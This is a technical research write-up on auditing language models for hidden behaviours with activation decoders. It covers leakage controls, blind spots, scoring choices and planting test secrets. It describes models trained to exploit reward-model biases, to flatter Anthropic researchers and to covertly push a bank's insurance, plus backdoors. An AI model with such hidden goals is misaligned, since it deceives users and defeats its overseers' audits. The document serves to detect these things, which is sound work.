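- **No training data.** Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.
- **All the training data.** Agents with an NLA again won more often than those without. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.
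- **Only the early training data, including the fabricated documents.** Agents did well simply by searching for terms such as "reward model", and the NLA gave no benefit. They also did better than agents with all the data, who tended to look for the cause in the later stages of training.

An auditor who has the incriminating documents and knows roughly where to look doesn't need a decoder. The NLA's contribution was most distinctive when the agent could not search any training data, but most audits failed even then.

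#### Reading or remembering

Some evidence suggests that the NLA was reading activations. It mentioned reward-model bias most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, and NLAs trained at the later layer did not mention it. If the NLA were only repeating information stored in its weights, the layer and the token should have mattered much less.

Other evidence suggests that the weights contributed. The sparse autoencoder was trained on generic text at the same layer, but it didn't start from the model's weights, and it never found the concept. That may also be because a sparse autoencoder needs to see a concept often in its training texts. Stronger evidence is that the NLA sometimes named the Oxford study itself. Plausibly, the activation encoded something like "exploits reward models" and the NLA's weights supplied the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as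 NLA training drawing out the model's latent knowledge.

Two more experiments would help separate these explanations. One would feed activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 on identical text to the same NLA. The other would initialize a new NLA with the ordinary model's weights and train it on the misaligned model's activations. The paper's auditing section reports neither. The result is still useful in practice, because a company auditing its own model would also have the model's weights. But the 12% to 15% success rate applies to the whole procedure, including the copied weights and the well-informed choice of layer, so it doesn't measure how well NLAs read activations.

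### What each control can show

No single control covers all the ways in which an answer can leak. The table sets out the main ones.

| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same question with no activation | Answers from the weights, the labels or the wording of the question | Text inversion; answers memorized for a model's fingerprint |
| Activations from another model on identical text | Text inversion; a word the decoder produces for any model | Memorized fingerprints |
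| A table of every model against every secret word | Words that the decoder overuses; confusion between similar words | Memorized fingerprints |
| Secrets kept out of the whole adaptation | Memorized answers and fingerprints; lucky choices of layer or prompt | Text inversion during the test |
| A text-only reader with the same training | Questions that don't require activations | Whether the decoder itself relied on the text |

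#### Removing or replacing the activation

The auditor can run an Activation Oracle without activations by leaving the placeholders in its prompt and injecting nothing. If the oracle still outputs "moon", it didn't need the activation to produce that answer. However, the oracle may behave oddly because an empty placeholder is an unfamiliar input, so the test is worth repeating with an average activation from the base model, which resembles the oracle's training inputs.

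A stronger test is to replace the activation with another model's activation on the same text, because this keeps everything the decoder could reconstruct from the words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used this control to rule out text inversion by frozen NLAs, and an auditor can run the same comparison on an adapted decoder. If a decoder adapted to the "moon" model also outputs "moon" when given activations from the base model or the "ship" model, the word comes from the adaptation.

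#### Comparing several models and words

In a table with one row for each model and one column for each word, a decoder that reads secrets has high values on the diagonal, where each model is paired with its own word. If the decoder has instead absorbed the word "moon", the values are high throughout the "moon" column.

The columns should include close alternatives, because a decoder can get the theme right and the detail wrong. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released NLA's reconstructor to judge which description best matched an activation. The NLA's own description matched better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it matched better than a copy with one claim made false in only 60% of 35 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. For a model that hides "moon", words such as "sun" and "star" are therefore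 a harder test than "book". An auditor also can't rely on the reconstructor to show which detail of a description leaked from the weights.

#### Holding out secrets

A secret counts as held out only if it stayed out of the labels, the training texts and the starting weights, and nobody used it to choose the settings. Blasi Núñez and colleagues' test on unseen words meets this standard. It is the only control in the table that addresses memorized fingerprints, since a decoder can't have learned which word belongs to a model it never trained on. But a decoder can still guess an unseen word from hints in the transcript, so the auditor also needs a control that uses identical text or a text-only reader.

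#### Training a reader that sees only text

A text-only reader receives the transcript up to the point where the auditor recorded the activation, and trains on the same questions and answers as the decoder. Without that training, it might do worse because it hadn't learned what kind of answer to give. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues tried such a reader, and it performed about as well as their oracle, but they were unsure of the experiment and don't consider it strong evidence. They also note that a reader built from the same model as the target can recompute the target's activations as it processes the text. A reader used to test a decoder for a fine-tuned model should therefore start from the base model, which doesn't contain the secret.

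The strength of the reader also matters. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to work out from a text when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. Qwen usually did better when given an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when given the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either. The NLA revealed information that Qwen could not report, but an auditor with a stronger model would not have needed the NLA to get it.

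The general rule behind these comparisons, given by Denamganaï, is that a tool that reads activations can outperform a reader of the transcript only on questions the transcript doesn't settle. In practice, the transcript settles many questions. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen was about to change its mind mid-calculation, about 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

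#### Why repetition is not a control

Auditors often trust an answer more if the decoder repeats it. This is a sensible check against invented details, but it doesn't protect against leakage. On Taboo, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall, and 94.3% of the time in the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten attempts agreed. But a decoder that learned "moon" from its labels will also repeat "moon", perhaps more consistently than one that has to read it from a faint signal.

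### When most of a gain is leakage

In an invented example, a frozen decoder names the secret on 20% of prompts, and the adapted decoder names it on 60%. Adaptation appears to have tripled the auditor's ability to find secrets. But when the auditor repeats the test with no activation, the frozen decoder never names the secret, while the adapted one still names it on 50% of prompts.

The simplest calculation subtracts 50 from 60 and credits the activation with 10 points. This is a little unfair to the decoder, because on half the prompts it would have been right anyway and had no opportunity to show that it could read the activation. Let a be the share of prompts on which the decoder is right without an activation, and r the share of the remaining prompts on which the activation supplies the answer. If having an activation never spoils an answer that the decoder would have got right without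 one, then:

score = a + (1 − a) × r

For the frozen decoder, a is 0 and the score is 0.2, so r is 0.2. For the adapted decoder, 0.6 = 0.5 + 0.5 × r, so r is again 0.2. Both decoders read the secret from activations equally well, and the whole 40-point gain comes from leakage. On a new target whose secret had not leaked, the adapted decoder should score about 20%.

This calculation accounts only for leaks that don't need an activation. If the adapted decoder had also memorized the target's fingerprint or become better at text inversion, some of the remaining 20% would not be genuine reading either.

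### How leakage can hide a blind spot

Training the decoder on one target can teach it that target's secret and also make it worse at reading the target's activations. The first effect raises the score and the second lowers it, so the score may barely change.

| Decoder | Right with no activation (a) | Right from the activation, on the remaining prompts (r) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0% | 60% | 60% |
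| Adapted | 50% | 20% | 60% |

After adaptation, the decoder has lost two thirds of its ability to read this secret, and it produces "moon" half the time even with no activation. It might also falsely report "moon" as the secret of a model that has no secret. An auditor who looked only at the scores would conclude that the adaptation had made no difference.

The oracles in which Fornasiere and colleagues found blind spots started from weights that already contained the behaviour they later failed to report. If those weights sometimes supplied the right answer, even the oracles' low scores overstate how well they read the behaviour from activations. Running the same oracles without activations would show whether this happened.

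## Choosing an adaptation and testing it in one audit

An auditor can't judge an adapted decoder from its answers alone, because leakage can hide a blind spot. They also need the frozen decoder's answers to the same questions, and a known secret on which to test both decoders. This is easiest to arrange if the auditor learns everything they can from the frozen decoder before training anything.

### The order of steps

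1. Run the frozen decoder on the target and save its answers. The auditor should choose the prompts, token positions, questions and scoring rules before reading any answers, and keep them for every later decoder.
2. Check the decoder's fit on ordinary topics and on those under suspicion. Since activation shift has no established cut-off, simple questions about the text are the more direct check.
3. If the base model is available, give the frozen decoder activation differences too. This takes one more pass through the base model and no training.
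4. Retrain only if the fit is poor, beginning with a short run.
5. Keep the frozen decoder running beside the adapted one, and investigate where they disagree.

If a theme appears only in the adapted decoder's output, that decoder may be reading the activations better, or the adaptation may have supplied the answer. The leakage controls can help determine which. A theme that appears only in the frozen decoder's output may be one the adapted decoder can't detect, or the frozen decoder may be misreading unfamiliar activations. To decide between these explanations, the auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from either decoder.

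One option is to compare the two models' activations directly, as in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*. This method trains no decoder, so it can't have learned to leave a word out. In 12 of 21 Taboo models, the secret word ranked first in at least one of the regions the method singled out, and 19 models had a region whose top words were recognisably related to the secret. A bias would be harder to recognise in a list of words than a secret word is.

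The auditor can also question the target about the disputed theme. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, an agent with ordinary chat access found the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time. It succeeded 51.6% to 58.0% of the time when it had tools in which a second model wrote many varied prompts and collected the target's replies. The agent could give these tools a hint about what to look for, and an auditor could use a disagreement between decoders as that hint.

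### Four common situations

The right starting point depends mainly on how heavily the developer trained the target and which related models the auditor has.

| Situation | Start with | Adapt when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune, base model available | Frozen decoder, on activations and differences | It fails simple questions on the suspected topics | Creating a blind spot in a decoder that worked |
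| Heavy further training | Frozen decoder, only to confirm that it fails | It fails on ordinary text; plan for a full run | No reliable old decoder to expose a blind spot |
| No clean base model | Decoders built from two relatives with different histories | No suitable relative exists | Both relatives share the behaviour |
| Several related fine-tunes available | One frozen decoder for all of them | Some of the fine-tunes have known secrets to train on | The decoder learns only one kind of secret |

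Auditors have the least protection when the target model has had heavy further training. If the old decoder fails on ordinary sentences, as the Qwen NLA did on Qwen2.5-Coder, its failure to mention a secret isn't evidence that there is none, and auditors can't use it to check the new decoder. They then have to rely more on direct questioning.

The same is true when no clean base model exists. One AuditBench model gives Anthropic researchers unduly positive feedback, and none of the tools that read its internals helped Sheshadri and colleagues' agent identify this behaviour. But another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the users it wrote claimed to work at Anthropic. With that tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

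An auditor with several fine-tunes whose secrets are unknown could also train a decoder on the activations of all but one and use it to read the one left out. If decoders learn to ignore whatever is always present during training, this decoder should be less likely to ignore a behaviour found only in the model left out. No experiment has tested this, and it wouldn't help with a behaviour that all the fine-tunes share.

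### A worked audit with invented numbers

All the results in this example are invented. A bank has fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model with LoRA to answer customers' questions. The model has also learned to steer customers towards the bank's own insurance, but the auditor doesn't know this. The auditor has the base model and an Activation Oracle trained on it.

The auditor writes 40 prompts about money, none of which mentions insurance. For each prompt, they ask the frozen oracle ten times what the assistant is trying to achieve. A language model, given no hint of what the auditor suspects, sorts the 400 answers into themes, and a theme counts for a prompt if it appears in at least three of the ten answers. Selling insurance counts as a theme for 12 of the prompts. The oracle also answers simple questions about the texts. It gets 90% right from the base model's activations but only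 74% from the target's, so the auditor decides to adapt the oracle.

An auditor would normally try a short run first, but this one gives both new oracles the full training recipe to compare the two kinds of adaptation on equal terms. Both train on the target's activations and the same generic texts, but one starts from the base model's weights and the other from the target's. The frozen oracle has already been trained for the same length on the base model. Each new oracle then answers the same 400 questions, and all three answer them again using the base model's activations.

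| Oracle (invented results) | Simple questions right, target | Insurance theme, target's activations | Insurance theme, base model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 74% | 12 of 40 prompts | 2 of 40 prompts |
| Retrained from base weights | 86% | 3 of 40 prompts | 2 of 40 prompts |
| Target-initialized | 87% | 13 of 40 prompts | 12 of 40 prompts |

An auditor who chose an oracle by its results on the simple questions would drop the frozen oracle, the only one whose answers mention insurance much more often for the target than for the base model. The retrained oracle is better at reading ordinary text, but its answers barely mention insurance.

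The target-initialized oracle mentions insurance most often, but it does so almost as often when the activations come from the base model, so the theme probably comes from the oracle's own weights. This is still a useful clue, because the retrained oracle was trained on the same texts and does not show this pattern, so the theme must have come from the target's weights.

Following this lead, the auditor asks the target about unexpected bills, lost luggage and broken boilers. The target recommends the bank's insurance in 31% of its replies, compared with 6% for the base model. That difference is much stronger evidence than anything the oracles produced, but the auditor might not have thought to ask these questions without the frozen oracle's answers.

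### Testing the recipe on a second secret

In a real audit, the target may not reveal its secret so easily. If the retrained oracle finds nothing, the auditor would have to decide how strongly that suggests there is no secret. The auditor could estimate this by planting a secret in a model and testing whether an oracle adapted with the same recipe detects it. This calibration test is a proposal, and nobody appears to have published one.

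The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the target to have a second, harmless behaviour, such as recommending trains over planes. They then adapt a new decoder to the copy with the same recipe they used for the target. The training labels must not mention trains. The auditor runs both the frozen decoder and the new one on the copy's activations and counts how often each decoder's output mentions the preference.

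Bersia and Gaintseva also put two secrets in one model, but never trained an oracle on that model. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend that future studies report how well an oracle works when it starts from the model under study. The calibration test would let an auditor measure this for a behaviour they know.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the frozen oracle reports the preference for trains on 16 of 40 prompts and the retrained one on 4. The recipe has then made the oracle worse at finding a behaviour that was present throughout its training, so the absence of insurance from its reports is weak evidence. If both oracles reported the preference equally often, that absence would be stronger evidence. If neither ever reported it, the auditor would learn nothing about the recipe from the test and should plant something easier to find. A target-initialized decoder also needs a run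 without activations, because the copy's weights contain the second secret.

#### Making a realistic copy

A poorly trained copy could make the test unreliable. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published models that had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models kept 85.7% of the original model's chat-quality score but only 46.7% of its score for how natural its reasoning looked. Retraining them with DPO recovered much of the loss. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer DPO to training on example answers alone, and advise against adding ordinary chat data by default.

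They also recommend weakening the fine-tuning after it is finished. For the calibration copy, this means:

copy = target + q × (change made by the second fine-tuning)

Here q ranges from 0, where the copy is the target again, to 1, where it has the second behaviour at full strength. One training run can therefore produce a strong and a weak version of the secret, and the weak one is probably the more realistic test. The auditor should check that each version shows the behaviour only in the right context and otherwise chats like the target.

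Each version of the target model needs its own adapted decoder. For an 8-billion-parameter model, adapting seven decoders would take about 3.5 H100 hours with short runs or 70 with full runs, so a short recipe is much easier to test properly.

#### What the test cannot show

Passing the test doesn't show that the decoder would report the unknown behaviour. How readable a behaviour is depends on how the model learned it, and the auditor knows how they planted the preference for trains but not how the target learned the unknown behaviour. When Szablewski and colleagues replaced the training data for the submarine quirk with newly generated examples, keeping the method and strength the same, the quirk generally became harder to find.

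The test also favours the frozen decoder, because the planted second secret is always newer than the base model. If the target's real secret dates from pretraining, the frozen decoder may miss it too, and a planted secret can't reproduce that situation. Detecting a preference that shows up in many conversations is also weak evidence that a decoder would detect a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it, since a failure gives the auditor a concrete reason to distrust the recipe.

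### Scoring choices that change the verdict

The same decoder can look useless or impressive depending on how the auditor scores it. Bauer and colleagues describe several examples of this from building their benchmark.

#### Yes/no questions

Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 30% whenever the true answer is yes and 10% whenever it is no. It always answers "No", so its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%, yet its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen yes case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen no case, which here is 1. Bauer and colleagues' original oracle had an AUC of 0.83 for sycophancy despite an accuracy of 0.50. The AUC also depended less than accuracy on how they worded the question.

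Bauer and colleagues think the tendency to answer "No" largely explains the poor sycophancy results that Jakkli and colleagues reported in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. But Jakkli and colleagues had already measured AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and got only about 0.55 to 0.60, so a badly placed threshold can't be the reason. They tested ten prompts with a hint about the user's opinion and ten without. An AUC from that few prompts has a standard error of about 0.13, so the two results may not conflict.

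The auditor can't compute an AUC for the target's secret because that requires cases with known answers. They can use the calibration copy to set the probability at which a "Yes" counts, then apply the same threshold to the target.

#### Enough token positions

When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to change its mind, it scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token's activation and 2.10 from the last 50. The oracle matched a language model that had the full text when it received activations from about 20 tokens, and beat that model when it received 50. They recommend using at least 20, and found that oracles also invent fewer details when they receive more activations. On Taboo, however, the single token that opens the assistant's turn worked best. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret to expect should try both that single token and a span of at least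 20, using the same positions for every decoder.

An NLA describes one activation at a time, so the auditor must decide how many descriptions to generate. On three of the four datasets in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, between 1.3% and 30% of positions gave a relevant description, depending on the dataset and model. If the relevant positions were scattered at random, then at the 30% rate, 20 descriptions would almost certainly include a relevant one. At the 1.3% rate, the chance would be only 23%, and the auditor would need about 230 descriptions to raise it to 95%.

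#### Near misses and extra guesses

Accepting close answers also narrows the gaps between decoders. On the cooperative models trained only on Taboo data, counting words such as "tree" for "leaf" raised the score of Bersia and Gaintseva's same-secret oracle from 35% to 51%, but the base oracle's only from 94% to 99%. A bias has no exact word to match, so a language model has to judge the answers. The auditor should include some answers about models without the bias, to measure how often the judge wrongly reports it.

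An audit's success rate also depends on how many guesses the agent is allowed. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of the agent's ten predictions was right. This is reasonable for generating leads, but it makes a decoder that offers many different explanations look better than it is.

#### Agreement across samples

Bauer and colleagues recommend keeping an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agree. On Taboo, this filter kept answers in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. The share of all cases with a correct answer fell from 46.6% to about 18%, so the filter discarded roughly three fifths of the correct answers and nearly all the wrong ones. It suits an auditor who can follow up only a few leads, but an auditor worried about missing something should also read the discarded answers.

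### Why agreement cannot expose a confident blind spot

The agreement filter works when wrong answers vary, but an oracle with a blind spot may give the same wrong answer every time. When Bersia and Gaintseva's strict Taboo models refused to reveal the word, the base oracle's uncertainty was 5.7 nats, about the same as an even choice among 300 words. The same-secret oracle's uncertainty was 0.2 nats, close to certainty. Neither oracle recovered the secret, but the filter would have rejected the base oracle's scattered guesses.

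In another example, an oracle trained on the "moon" model gave its top word a probability of 85% and "moon" almost none. If it put 85% on the same wrong word every time, at least eight of ten samples would agree on that word in 82% of cases, so the filter would let most of these errors through.

Jakkli and colleagues saw a similar failure with an ordinary oracle. They gave Qwen arithmetic problems and asked the oracle which number the model was about to produce. The oracle answered "the number 10" for problems whose answers ranged from −8,369 to 2,408. Comparing different problems showed that this answer was uninformative, but repeated sampling would have made it look dependable.

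Filtering by agreement can favour the worse decoder. An adapted oracle that consistently gives the same wrong answer will have more answers left after filtering than a frozen one whose answers vary but are sometimes right. The auditor should therefore compare the two decoders' unfiltered answers first. Agreement between the decoders is stronger evidence than agreement within one, because they trained on different activations, but both can still miss a behaviour that the base model already had.

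### Error bars over models

An auditor who tests a recipe on several models has to decide what counts as one observation. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried 140 prompts on each of seven models, which gives 980 answers at each token position. But positions before the user's prompt give only one activation per model, so the 980 answers at each of those positions count as about seven observations.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues averaged their validation results over seven models and two training runs, for 14 results in all. When one model switched from failure to success in one run, the average rose by about 7 percentage points. With a single training run there would be only seven results, and the same switch would move the average by about 14 points.

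The error bar should therefore come from the spread between models:

standard error = s / √M

Here M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of their success rates. If a decoder always succeeds on three of seven models and always fails on the other four, the average is 43%, s is 53 points and the standard error is 20 points. Treating the 980 answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.6 points, which makes the result look more than ten times as precise as it is.

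Success is less all-or-nothing at other positions, but the problem remains. For N answers in total, m answers per model and a correlation ρ between answers about the same model, the equivalent number of independent answers is:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, the 980 answers are worth about 66.

To compare two decoders, the auditor should take the difference between their scores on each model, because some secrets are hard for every decoder. If the decoders were equally good, one of them would win on all seven models 1.6% of the time by luck, and on six or more 12.5% of the time, so six wins are weak evidence. In the bank example, the gap between 12 and 3 prompts is evidence about two particular oracles reading one target, but the auditor can't estimate an error bar for the recipe from a single calibration copy.

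The test models should also differ in the training method used to instill their secrets. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained their cake-fact models with the examples in two other orders, readability stayed nearly the same, but it varied much more between training methods. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, averaged over all their tools, succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor who has tested seven copies made in the same way will probably learn more from an eighth made differently than from another thousand prompts on the first seven.
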